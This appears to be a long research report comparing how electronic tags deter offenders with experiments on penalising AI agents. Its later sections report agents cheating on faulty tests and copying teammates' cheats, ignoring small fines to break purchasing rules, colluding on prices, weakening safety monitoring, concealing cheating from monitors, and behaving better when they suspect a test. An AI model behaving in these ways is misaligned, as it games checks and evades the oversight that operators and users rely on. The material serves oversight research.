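Home confinement may explain much of the benefit of curfew tags. Someone who spends up to 12 hours a day indoors has less time to steal from shops, with or without a tag. Brunton-Smith couldn't separate the effect of the tag from that of the curfew because everyone in the tagged group had both. Deterrence may still play a part, since wearers could be staying home because they fear a penalty for breaking curfew. But that is different from the tag deterring them from stealing when they are out.

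A trial could separate the tag's effect from the curfew's by giving everyone a curfew and tagging only some of them at random. Brunton-Smith describes a 1997 review that found two randomised studies comparing tags with an ordinary curfew. Neither showed a significant benefit from the tag. Most of the people in them were at low risk of reoffending, so there was little crime to prevent. The tags may also have revealed offences that would otherwise have gone undetected.

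Confinement is a much weaker explanation for the GPS results. Some of the men were on a home curfew after early release, but the evaluation accounted for this. Closer supervision is a more plausible explanation. Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that prison and probation staff spent about 140,000 hours on the scheme, or roughly 40 hours for each completed order, mostly checking location data. A man whose probation officer asks why he was near a particular shop on Tuesday may change his habits because of the conversation. But closer supervision might also be expected to produce more warnings or recalls, and the scheme had no detectable effect on either.

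Sending people back to prison can also reduce their offending, which can be mistaken for deterrence. MOPAC (2025), the London mayor's office for policing and crime, reported that domestic abusers fitted with GPS tags after prison were 45% less likely to be charged with an offence in the following year than in the year before. But 232 of the 639 people tagged went back to prison for breaking their conditions, so they had fewer opportunities to offend. People also tend to enter such a scheme after an unusually bad period, so some would probably have offended less anyway. There was no comparison group to show how many.

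Selection can also make tags look less effective than they are. Di Tella and Schargrodsky mention a study in Georgia in which tagged violent offenders, who would otherwise have been released without a tag, reoffended at about the same rate as untagged offenders. If officials had picked the more dangerous people for tagging, an equal rate could mean that the tags reduced reoffending. Tagged offenders in Florida may also have been more dangerous than untagged ones, since interviews suggested that about one in three would otherwise have gone to prison.

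Extra detection by tags can also hide a benefit. Sinclair and McAlonan cite a 2024 study in one American state in which people with GPS tags were 19 percentage points less likely to complete their supervision than people without tags. The tagged people may have behaved worse, or the tags may have exposed more violations. Reoffending data are less affected by this problem than recall or completion rates, though matching a tag's location to a crime can still help to convict someone.

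| Study | Comparison | Result | Main alternative to deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bales and colleagues | Supervision without a tag | 31% lower failure rate | Unmeasured differences between groups |
| Di Tella and Schargrodsky | Prison | Re-arrests 11–16 points lower | Harm done by prison |
| Brunton-Smith | Community order without a tag | Reoffending 11 points lower, reconvictions 5 | Confinement at home |
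| Sinclair and McAlonan | Similar men in other police areas | Reoffending 7 points lower | Closer supervision |
| Youle and colleagues | Release without an alcohol tag | No significant difference in recalls | Extra detection hiding a benefit |
| MOPAC | The same people a year earlier | 45% less likely to face a charge | Time back in prison |

None of the studies here ran the cleanest test of deterrence, which would give everyone the same tag, curfew and supervision, and randomly vary how often officials penalise a breach. Researchers would have to tell wearers which policy applied to them, since a penalty that nobody expects can't deter. They would also need to count crimes from police records, because the tag's alerts would miss most of them.

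A change in enforcement policy could provide a weaker test at little cost. If short breaches rise in London during the Metropolitan Police pilot but not in other forces' areas, researchers could check whether wearers are also committing more crime or are only late more often.

### What the studies support for wearers

A curfew with a tag probably reduces offending while the tag is on. There is a lot of data from England and Wales, and the gap in offending was widest in the months when people wore tags. Deterrence probably explains some of this, but nobody has measured how much. Courts have good evidence for choosing a tag over prison, but very little evidence that a few months of tagging will change someone permanently.

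The evidence is weakest for some of the groups most often tagged. A third of wearers in England and Wales are on court bail, a group for which the pooled studies show no benefit. The most favourable British results come from people serving community and suspended sentences, who now make up only about 15% of wearers.

An agency that already detects most breaches should spend any extra money on responding to them. It can reasonably expect better compliance with curfews and drinking bans, because it would be penalising breaches of those rules. Given the results of the four-site trial of HOPE, it shouldn't count on a large fall in other crime.

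## Interviews and surveys of wearers and officers

Reoffending rates don't show whether a wearer stays at home because he fears getting caught or because he has an early shift. Researchers have tried to find out by asking wearers, and have also asked officers how much they trust the monitoring data.

In Florida, Bales and colleagues supplemented their statistical study with face-to-face interviews of 105 wearers, 36 supervising officers and 20 administrators in 14 counties. The British samples of wearers are smaller. Nacro's *Enhancing the rehabilitative impact of electronic monitoring* reports a survey that 57 people completed between April and October 2025. Nacro is a charity that helps people after prison, and all the respondents had received its support and worn a tag in the previous three years. Of the 57, 45 had a curfew tag.

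*Electronic Monitoring of Domestic Abuse Perpetrators on Licence* (Foster and Youle, 2026) evaluated a government scheme that tags people leaving prison who are at risk of committing domestic abuse. Foster and Youle asked probation officers to pass on invitations to 1,567 wearers. Thirteen wearers completed a survey and nine gave an interview. Of the 1,686 probation officers they contacted, 162 completed a survey and eight gave an interview.

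### Why wearers comply

Seven of the 13 wearers in the domestic abuse survey agreed that the tag would catch them if they did something wrong. Even if the 13 were a random sample, the share of all wearers on the scheme who think so could be anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths. Ten said the tag was a constant reminder of their conditions. A reminder can work without fear, by helping someone who means to comply but forgets.

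Of Nacro's respondents, 20 said the tag had helped them stay on track or make better decisions, 19 said it hadn't and 14 were unsure. One person Nacro supports had asked to keep the tag on after the order ended, and went back to crime the day after it came off. This account is more persuasive than a general statement about good choices because it describes an act, and one that reflects badly on the speaker. But it's unclear whether the tag had worked through fear or by giving the person's day some structure.

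Interviewees in both British studies mentioned routine. One wearer on the domestic abuse scheme said the tag kept him to a pattern of going to work and coming home. An officer who supports victims thought one man behaved better because his curfew kept him out of the pub. In that case the curfew worked by confining him, and he may never have thought about detection.

Family can give wearers a reason to comply or a reason to breach. A father whose daughter lived an hour and a half away by train told Nacro that his 7pm curfew ruled out seeing her after school. Probation refused him a later curfew without giving a reason. In the survey, 52% of people with both a curfew and family or caring responsibilities said the curfew made those responsibilities harder to meet. Women in Prison (2026), a briefing based on women's own stories, also stresses caring duties and experiences of abuse. Nacro knows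 of women whom probation sent back to prison because they broke their conditions while fleeing an abuser. A more certain penalty would not have deterred them from leaving, and it would be wrong to want it to.

A tag might also give its wearer an excuse to refuse old associates, who may accept "I'm on tag" more readily than a plain no. The evidence for this is thin. Five of the 13 wearers said the tag kept them away from situations that could get them into trouble, and three disagreed. People told Nacro that the tag helped them resist temptation, particularly drink and drugs. Both findings could equally reflect fear or more evenings at home.

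Several wearers thought the rules were unfair. Some on the domestic abuse scheme called the tag "overkill", and one described the law against coercive behaviour as "daft". The father with the 7pm curfew said that curfew decisions felt like a lottery. Yet he would have moved even further away to keep his probation officer, who listened to him. He resented the rule but wanted to cooperate with someone he trusted, and a single question about fairness could easily miss that.

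These motives are hard to separate by asking, but they predict different behaviour.

| Main reason for complying | What should happen if it is the real one |
|---|---|
| Fear of detection | Breaches rise when wearers learn that the tag has failed or that nobody responds |
| Routine | Compliance survives a dead battery but not the loss of a job |
| Family | Breaches cluster around visits, school runs and illness |
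| An excuse for associates | A visible tag helps even if nobody monitors it |
| A sense of fairness | Breaches rise after an unexplained refusal or a mistaken warning |

The Florida study allows a rough check of this kind, because some wearers had GPS tags and others had radio-frequency tags, which can't track them away from home. If wearers complied mainly because the tag would expose their movements, GPS tags should prevent many more failures. Bales and colleagues found that GPS tags led to only 6% fewer failures than radio-frequency tags. Perhaps exposure matters less than wearers and officers think, or perhaps people with radio-frequency tags believe they are tracked everywhere.

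### What wearers think the tag can see

The survey statement about getting caught combined two beliefs, that the tag would detect an offence and that somebody would act on it. A wearer can believe the first but not the second.

Either belief can affect behaviour even when it is wrong. One probation officer on the domestic abuse scheme assumed that the system monitored exclusion zones automatically, and so hadn't ticked the box that switched monitoring on. A wearer who believed the zone was monitored would have had just as much reason to stay out of it. One victim felt much safer believing that the perpetrator wore a tag, but learned near the end of his probation that nobody had ever fitted one.

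A breach tests a wearer's belief that officials will respond. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that they respond to 90% of breaches and a 20% chance that they respond to only 10%. He then puts the chance of a response to his first breach at 74%. If none comes, his estimate for the next breach falls to 35% under Bayes' rule, and after a second unanswered breach it falls to 14%. A wearer who began with more doubt would lose his fear of a response sooner.

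Real wearers may learn more slowly, because a penalty can arrive days later. One man told Nacro about a warehouse job that started before his curfew ended. Probation wanted a rota and a letter from the employer, but he had only a text message, and the office had closed for the weekend. He went to work anyway and was not recalled to prison, but he described being afraid that he would be.

An officer who works with victims described another wearer who left his tag uncharged 11 or 12 times, reportedly entered an exclusion zone, and received only a written warning. He may have learned that breaches had few consequences, or he may have been careless from the start. None of these studies questioned the same wearers before and after a breach, which researchers would need to do to find out how beliefs change.

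### When the tag is wrong

Eighteen people in Nacro's survey (33%) said their tag hadn't worked properly, and about 11 of them said this happened often. One respondent's tag didn't register in his ground-floor bathroom, so he couldn't have a bath after 7pm. A woman in an old house with thick walls had a base unit that went off at night for weeks, reporting her missing. The monitoring company told her that her duvet might be blocking the signal from the tag on her wrist, and she slept with that arm outside the covers for months.

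Some wearers said faults had sent them back to prison. A man Nacro calls Ronnie said his equipment reported him leaving home for 30 seconds at 2:30am on 56 consecutive days. He said this was a glitch, but that a court gave him a three-year sentence for it. Nacro gives only his account, and the sentence seems long for such short absences, so there may be more to the case. But an absence of the same length at the same minute every night looks much more like a machine fault than a man going out. Plotting the alerts by time of day would have shown this within the first week or two.

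Losing work is a more common harm. Among Nacro's respondents who had a job or wanted one, 60% said the tag and curfew made it harder to get or keep work. One self-employed man turned down a two-month contract worth about £10,000 because probation wouldn't move his tagging address, and he was still out of work a year later. Bales and colleagues found that tags harmed wearers' family lives and job prospects in Florida. Most of this harm comes from the conditions and the stigma, and would remain even if every alert were true. False alerts add to it when the wearer has to leave a shift or stay near the base unit to prove he is at home.

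The accounts in Nacro's report mostly describe people becoming more cautious after false alerts rather than refusing to cooperate. Ronnie stopped leaving the house in case the tag malfunctioned, and others were too anxious to go out at all. A monitoring centre would record them as perfectly compliant, even though they were missing the services that probation wanted them to use and were less likely to find work.

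Some people interfered with a tag because the system had failed them. One wearer couldn't reach the monitoring company about an alcohol tag that was too tight and went to hospital. Staff there cut it off and found an infection underneath. Another wearer said the company had advised cutting off a tag because of swelling. Either removal could trigger a correct tamper alert even though the wearer wasn't trying to escape.

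False alerts also weaken deterrence if officials punish people for them. The wearer in the earlier example valued an evening out at £50, would pay £1,000 to avoid a penalty, and stayed in because going out carried a 9% chance of one. If faults give him a 5% chance of a penalty even when he stays in, going out adds only four percentage points, or £40, to his expected cost. That is less than the £50 the evening is worth to him, so he now has a reason to go out. Nacro recommends a fast review whenever a tag breach sends someone back to prison, with the power to reverse the decision if the equipment was at fault. That would protect the wearer and restore some of the deterrent.

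### How far officers trust the data

Of the 155 probation officers who had used the domestic abuse scheme, 64% said it helped them manage risk day to day. But 60% of all the officers surveyed lacked confidence in obtaining tag data, and 62% in interpreting it.

These answers are compatible if officers value the tag for more than its data. Many believed the fear of getting caught deterred wearers, though the scheme had no significant effect on recorded domestic violence in an early comparison with a matched group. Officers also found wearers more honest in meetings when both sides knew a map existed. One officer used the map to confirm that a wearer was staying at the address he had given.

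Officers were more cautious about using the data to prove a breach. One had received a wrong breach report because the monitoring company hadn't phoned the right person, though another called the notifications "excellent". Officers had to specify a period when requesting location data, which felt like guessing if they didn't know when something had happened. The company began sending fuller evidence automatically in February 2025, while the research was under way, so some of the complaints may be out of date.

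Probation staff who work with victims thought probation officers left too many breaches unenforced, and blamed a culture of avoiding recall. The officers said that breach information often came too late or with too little detail for them to act on. Both explanations could be right, and Foster and Youle couldn't establish where the delays arose.

Police officers' beliefs about the courts could also matter, even if they are mistaken. If officers expect a judge to renew the same bail conditions after a breach, they may make fewer arrests, so fewer breaches reach a judge and more wearers see that nothing happens after a breach. Renewing the conditions may be reasonable, for example if the defendant missed his curfew because of a cancelled train. Matching police breach records to bail decisions would show how often courts leave the conditions unchanged, and for which kinds of breach.

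### Who answers and what they risk

The domestic abuse evaluation invited only people who hadn't gone back to prison by the time it recruited, which left out many of those who could have explained the most about why they breached. Probation officers also controlled the invitations and may not have passed them all on. Nacro's survey has a different bias. People who had trouble with a tag may have been more willing to answer, and the charity wants the government to fix such problems before it tags more people.

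Wearers also have reasons to give answers the authorities will find acceptable. The domestic abuse survey was anonymous, but the request to take part came through the officer who can start a recall to prison. Several wearers credited their own initiative, not the tag, for changes in their behaviour. They may be right, but this is also a sensible thing to tell the authorities, and it is more flattering than admitting to fear. Some wearers may not know why their behaviour changed.

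In Florida, wearers' and officers' opinions about whether tags reduced misconduct agreed with the statistical results. This makes the interviews more credible on whether tags work, but wearers and officers could still be wrong about why.

Probation officers are already supposed to compare what wearers say with what they do. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Effective Practice* (2026), published alongside the October joint inspection, includes a desk aid that prompts officers to consider whether monitoring data confirm or challenge what a wearer has told them. It also includes a training video that draws on a User Voice survey of tagged people.

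### Asking an AI agent for its reasons

A reviewer can use an AI agent's explanation to decide where to look, but shouldn't close an alert on the explanation alone. If an agent switched off logging and gave a full disk as the reason, the reviewer can check how full the disk was. This is like comparing a wearer's address with the map.

A claim about motive needs a different test, because no single log entry can confirm it. Suppose an agent doesn't open customer records and explains that its task didn't require them. If that is the real reason, it should also leave them closed when it has reason to think nobody is watching. The company can test this by running many copies on the same task with dummy records, changing only what they are led to believe about the monitor. If more copies open the records when led to think they are unobserved, the explanation was at best incomplete.

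Testing every copy also avoids the bias that arises when only volunteers answer. The incentive to give acceptable answers remains, and it may be stronger than it is for people, because developers can train a model to give explanations that people like. Even a confession is weaker evidence if training rewarded confessions.

False alerts about agents can still make the company's staff less willing to cooperate. An engineer whose agent keeps stopping for no good reason may move the work to an unmonitored account. The company should explain each block, offer a quick way to contest it, and check whether teams with many false alerts are sending less of their work through the monitor.

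The wearers' reasons for complying, such as avoiding prison or being able to visit a daughter after school, don't apply to an AI agent, so they can't be used to infer why an agent would comply.

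## Experiments on whether deterrence works on AI agents

An AI agent can't go to prison, but it might respond to other penalties. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tried warnings, audits, fines and suspensions on agents in simulated offices, markets and towns. Penalties changed behaviour a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the agent still gained from breaking the rule after the penalty.

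### What deterrence requires

Deterrence can work on an agent only if the agent knows the rule and has some idea of the chance of detection. The penalty has to matter to the agent's choice and fall on whatever made that choice, and the choice has to change with the expected cost. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write the condition about cost as a formula for firms that could profit from colluding:

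*p* × *S* ≥ Δ*π*

Here *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. A tagged offender weighs a £50 evening out against his expected penalty in the same way.

An agent without memory between tasks can't learn from experience how likely it is to be caught, as an offender wearing a monitor can. An operator can state the odds in the instructions, but the agent usually can't check them.

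Knowing the rule may do little to change an agent's behavior. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces figures from 2025 tests in which cheating occurred in 80% of runs, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat". An agent may also think it has permission, in which case a threat would not deter it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. It said this might be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

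It is hard to find a penalty that matters during a short task. An agent that has nearly finished loses almost nothing if someone stops it, and a ten-minute task ends before a reviewer with an hour's backlog sees the alert. The threat therefore has to involve something that outlasts the task. It could involve the user's money, since operators routinely tell agents to save it. It could also involve what happens to later versions of the model, but it is much less clear that this affects what current agents do.

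When an operator runs 1,000 copies of a model and one misbehaves, it is unclear which copies to penalise. If the operator shuts down that copy, no information about the shutdown reaches the other 999. Retraining the model affects all of them, including the copies that behaved well. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies, so the other 999 may well be about to do the same thing.

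In principle, copying could also strengthen deterrence. Suppose 1,000 copies each break a rule once, the monitor detects 1% of breaches, and a single detection leads the developer to retrain the model. The chance of retraining is then over 99.99%. Even a poor monitor would be almost certain to catch at least one copy, which could deter a model that considered all its copies and aimed to avoid retraining. The same model might also have the strongest reason to hide its actions.

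### Threats during use and penalties in training

A threat made during use can work only through what the agent expects, but a penalty in training can work even if the model doesn't remember it or expect another. The developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make low-scoring behaviour less likely. Every copy of the trained model inherits the change, however short its task, so training avoids most of the problems with memory and copying.

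However, training can penalise only what somebody detects. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. Open cheating is then nine times as likely as concealed cheating to lower the model's score, so the model may learn to conceal its cheating instead of stopping. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites experiments in which this happened.

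Fewer alerts after such training could therefore mean less cheating or better concealment. To help tell which, a developer can keep a second monitor out of training and use it only to measure the result. If alerts from the training monitor fall by 90% but alerts from the second monitor fall by only 20%, much of the apparent improvement is probably concealment.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

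Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents from bypassing the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work, in which software marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where the record had no such labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

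Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record cheated too. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and that its author had been penalised. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether punishing one agent deters another, but the note included both the reversal and the penalty, so either could have caused the drop.

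Rejection was hardly a penalty, so this result does not show that agents ignore penalties. In the experiments with automatic labels, the software also marked correct code as rejected, because the code failed the faulty test. An agent whose cheating was rejected was therefore no worse off than one that had solved the problem properly. In the formula, *S* was close to zero, and even certain detection could not have made up for that. A company can create the same incentive by accident if it grades its agents with faulty tests.

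The study also found that seeing an accepted cheat influenced agents mostly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem in that conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. What an agent learns from a penalty is probably also mostly lost when the conversation ends.

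### Fines for a purchasing agent

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested fines more directly. Twelve models each acted as a company's cost-conscious purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. For purchases over $1,000, an environmental regulation required the supplier to have a certificate. The cheapest supplier with the certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some versions of the instructions also described an audit and a fine.

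| Chance of an audit, as described | Fine | Chance at which the fine cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 100% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33% |

When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models complied every time. Adding the small, unlikely fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Five models stayed at 100%. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

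The small fine lowered compliance in more models when the instructions merely mentioned that the regulation existed. Compliance fell from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5 and from 71% to 20% for DeepSeek V3.2. Each combination had at most 25 trials, so any single figure could be off by about ten points, but these drops are far larger.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which a fine for late pickups made more parents late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. The comparison seems apt for models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which obeyed the bare command but did a calculation once they were given numbers. Such models respond to the expected penalty, which is one of the conditions for deterrence, but this also makes a weak penalty worse than none. The experiment can't show whether the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, as it seems to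 for people, because the chance of an audit and the size of the fine rose together.

The company would have paid the fine, not the agent. An agent can therefore respond to a penalty even if it has nothing of its own to lose, as long as it is trying to save money for whoever would pay.

With the small fine in place, learning that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. This effect was much larger than the one Vaid found when agents learned that a teammate had been penalised. One likely reason is that the purchasing agents had a good honest option, which was to use a more expensive supplier, while the only honest options for Vaid's agents were to fail a test or give up.

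When the small fine applied and an employee said the purchase was urgent, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model.

### Penalties in simulated markets

AI agents that set prices or output for competing firms often drift towards collusion without being told to collude. Three teams have tested whether warnings or penalties stop them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a similar game with a small DeepSeek model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had models from three companies choose how much of two products to make.

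Garra and *Collusion Risks* use indexes on which 0 is normal competition and 1 is what a monopolist would achieve.

| Experiment | Measure of collusion | No intervention | Words only | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garra | Price index | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| *Collusion Risks* | Profit index | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

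In the first two experiments, "words only" means a statement that someone was monitoring the market or the agents' behaviour, and in the last it means a written ban on collusion. Garra's figures come from the version of the instructions that produced the most collusion, with seven runs per condition. The differences in *Collusion Risks* are small compared with their margins of error.

Unlike the others, the fines in *Collusion Risks* failed, and their small size is enough to explain why. Colluding raised profits about 23% above the competitive level, while the fines, set by another AI agent, generally took only a few per cent of profit, so colluding was still more profitable than competing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' penalties started with a warning, then rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could include suspension from the market.

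Their result is the strongest evidence here that penalties can restrain AI agents, and it held for all six combinations of models. But the software that imposed fines looked for the same signs of a divided market that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid those signs. The agents also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it, which could have reduced collusion even without fines. The threat alone was rarely enough, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension.

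Garra's penalties worked without any threat. The experiment deducted expected damages from the profits that the agents saw, without telling them why, and a search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The agents adapted over a long session as they found that high prices earned less. An agent that makes one payment and stops would never get that feedback.

A penalty that applies only above a threshold lets an agent misbehave below it without punishment. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines merchants that lose reputation when complaints exceed a tolerated level. A perfectly calculating merchant could lie as often as possible without exceeding that level, and the harm it could do this way rises from 0.023 to 0.088 on the paper's scale if the detection rate falls to 30%. A language model told to exploit the tolerance misjudged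 it, lied far too often and ruined its reputation. More capable models may be better at exploiting it.

### Punishment in simulated societies

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents, all running on a Grok model, in a simulated town where they could work, talk and vote, but also steal, punch, intimidate and burn down buildings. Any victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate penalty. In one version, the chance of proof matched Australian figures for how often police take action over similar crimes. In the other, a signed record of every action made proof certain whenever a report matched a crime.

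With the signed record, the share of reports proven rose from 42% to 92%, and crimes over five runs fell from 154 to 118. One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes across the two versions and received 54 of the 57 penalties. It typically offended again within about an hour of simulated time. Among the other nine agents, crimes fell from 28 to 11.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions didn't deter the agent that received them. One reason may be that, by their own rough calculation, the expected punishment was smaller than the gain from the crime. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven, but only about a third of crimes were reported. The expected loss was therefore about 69 points when proof was certain and 34 when it wasn't. With certain proof, the expected loss would have matched the gain if victims and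 witnesses had reported 38% of crimes.

A larger penalty might still have failed with Anchor, because its profile told it to create conflict and its written reasoning treated each report as more conflict, so the penalty gave it what it had been told to seek. The fall in crime among the other agents is more encouraging, but the instructions in the signed-record version also stated that reported crimes were always proven. That sentence may have deterred them as much as the proof did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also mention a simulation, *Law in Silico* (2025), in which crime fell when agents thought punishments were harsher.

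Older experiments gave agents the power to punish each other. In Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by holding back. In every round, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to fine or reward one another and a group without that power. Human players in the original study mostly ended up in the group with fines and contributed a lot.

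Copies of Llama 3.3 also joined that group almost every time and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, but they gave only about six punishments for every 100 rewards. They probably cooperated more because of their training than because of the threat of a fine. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, mostly avoided the group with fines and contributed little or nothing in 69% of cases. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested small models and found that the option to punish had no useful effect and that agents sometimes punished contributors. All these models are well behind current ones, so the results are better evidence of how much models vary than of how today's agents would behave.

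### When an agent suspects a test

Models can change their behaviour when they infer that someone is testing them. This is a particular problem for deterrence research, because a warning about monitoring is also a hint that the situation is a test.

Suppose agents cheat in 30% of runs when they think a task is real and in 2% when they suspect a test. If 40% of agents suspect a test, measured cheating will be about 19%. Researchers then add a warning that an auditor is watching. If the warning raises the share of suspicious agents to 80%, measured cheating falls to about 8%, even though agents that think the task is real still cheat in 30% of runs. In everyday use, the warning would appear in every agent's instructions, and agents might soon stop taking it as a sign of a test.

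Okamoto and colleagues tried to limit this problem by placing the request in an ordinary workplace chat. Their comparisons between different fines are also fairly safe from it, because every version with a fine mentioned an audit. Garra's deductions were hidden, so they gave the agents no such hint.

Agents that suspect a scenario isn't real can also look worse than they are. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the crimes in their town were moves in a game. An agent that robs a fictional neighbour, in a world whose rules offer robbery as an option, might leave a real customer's account alone. The best check would use tasks that agents can't distinguish from their normal work, but researchers would have to make sure that a breach did no real damage.

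### Alternatives to threatening agents

Developers mostly rely on training models to have good values. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains why they should act in certain ways and generally puts human oversight ahead of other aims when they conflict. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values that October, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A model that has absorbed such values should behave well even when nobody would catch it, which a threat cannot make it do.

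There is some evidence that this can work. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while every OpenAI model tested cheated more when it could see this. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Okamoto and colleagues found that some models treated the regulation as binding whatever the fine, although even those models broke it when they faced a deadline. Developers' descriptions of their training didn't predict which models would treat the regulation as binding.

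Another approach is to reward agents for reporting problems. Competition authorities similarly show leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess. Agents' reports may reveal what a monitor missed, and other agents respond to them. When one teammate in Vaid's experiments had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. After one warning from an honest teammate, 12 did, and after two warnings, two did. The warnings worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

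Rewards for reporting also give agents an incentive to invent problems, or to cause one and then report it. Operators would need to check reports against logs before rewarding them. They should also hide the reporter's identity from other agents, since offenders in the simulated town attacked agents that had reported them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems something to lose, namely the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that an AI with its own goals and no legal standing would have little reason to cooperate with people who could switch it off or change its goals at any time. If it had these rights, both sides would have more to gain from trading peacefully than from conflict.

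They are right that a threat works only on an agent with something to lose. But their argument concerns systems with lasting goals, and an agent that runs for only ten minutes has no use for a bank account. Copying also complicates ownership, because a court would have to decide whether a contract bound one copy or all of them. Property would also give a system with bad goals more means to pursue them. The proposal may matter for future systems, but it is of little use to someone running a monitor now.

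### Penalties on companies

The conditions for deterrence fit the companies that build and run agents much better than they fit the agents themselves. A company knows the law, keeps records, owns assets and will still exist when the penalty arrives. Anthropic notes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. A fine imposed two years later will not deter an agent whose task took ten minutes, but a company can expect to pay it and plan for it.

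Scale also makes a company more likely to be caught. If its agents break a rule 10,000 times and regulators detect 1% of breaches, the regulators will find about 100. But if each breach saves the company $2,400, it gains $24 million, so the fine would have to exceed $240,000 per detected breach to remove the profit. A fine of $7,200 per detected breach would cost the company only $720,000.

Penalties on companies can also change what their agents do. Okamoto's purchasing agents took account of a fine that their employer would pay. An employer facing a serious fine also has good reason to block the purchase in software, whatever the agent would choose. Hyland-Wood and colleagues similarly note that courts, contracts and regulation still apply to the organisations behind agents, provided there is evidence of what the agents did.

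Getting that evidence may be difficult when the law depends on intent. *Collusion Risks* argues that competition law mostly punishes firms for agreeing to collude, but AI agents can raise prices together without any firm asking them to. It proposes that before companies use agents in a market, they should have to show through behavioural tests that the agents don't collude. Testing behaviour would be more practical than establishing intent, but the tests would show little if agents behaved better in them than in the market.

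Liability also has to fall on the company that could have prevented the harm. An operator can restrict an agent's permissions but usually can't retrain the model. The developer can retrain the model but may not know what access an operator has given the agent. Fining only the operator would do little to correct a fault in a model that thousands of operators use.

### Using penalties in an AI monitoring system

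An operator should state rules to agents as commands and leave out small or unlikely penalties. Mentioning such penalties helped none of the models that already complied with the command alone, and made some of them comply much less. If an agent works towards a measurable payoff over many rounds, the operator can deduct a penalty from that payoff for each breach caught. The penalty must be larger when the monitor catches a smaller share of breaches. If breaking a rule gains the agent 10 points and the monitor catches one breach in five, the penalty must be at least 50 points for each breach caught.

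The operator should also remove detected cheats from any record that other agents can read, and mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Vaid recommends the hidden tests, but none of these experiments tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops other agents from copying it. Removal is a precaution that has little downside as long as investigators keep their own copy.

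Because models differ so much, the operator should repeat the tests whenever the model changes. The tests should cover no penalty, a weak penalty and a strong penalty, with an urgent deadline added to each. A model that complies only when the penalty is strong is weighing the expected penalty, and will probably break the rule when it estimates that detection is unlikely. Even after good results, the operator should keep holding actions that could do lasting damage for approval. The experiments involved toner cartridges, simulated profits and fictional crimes, and they can't show whether an expected penalty would stop an agent from doing something seriously harmful.
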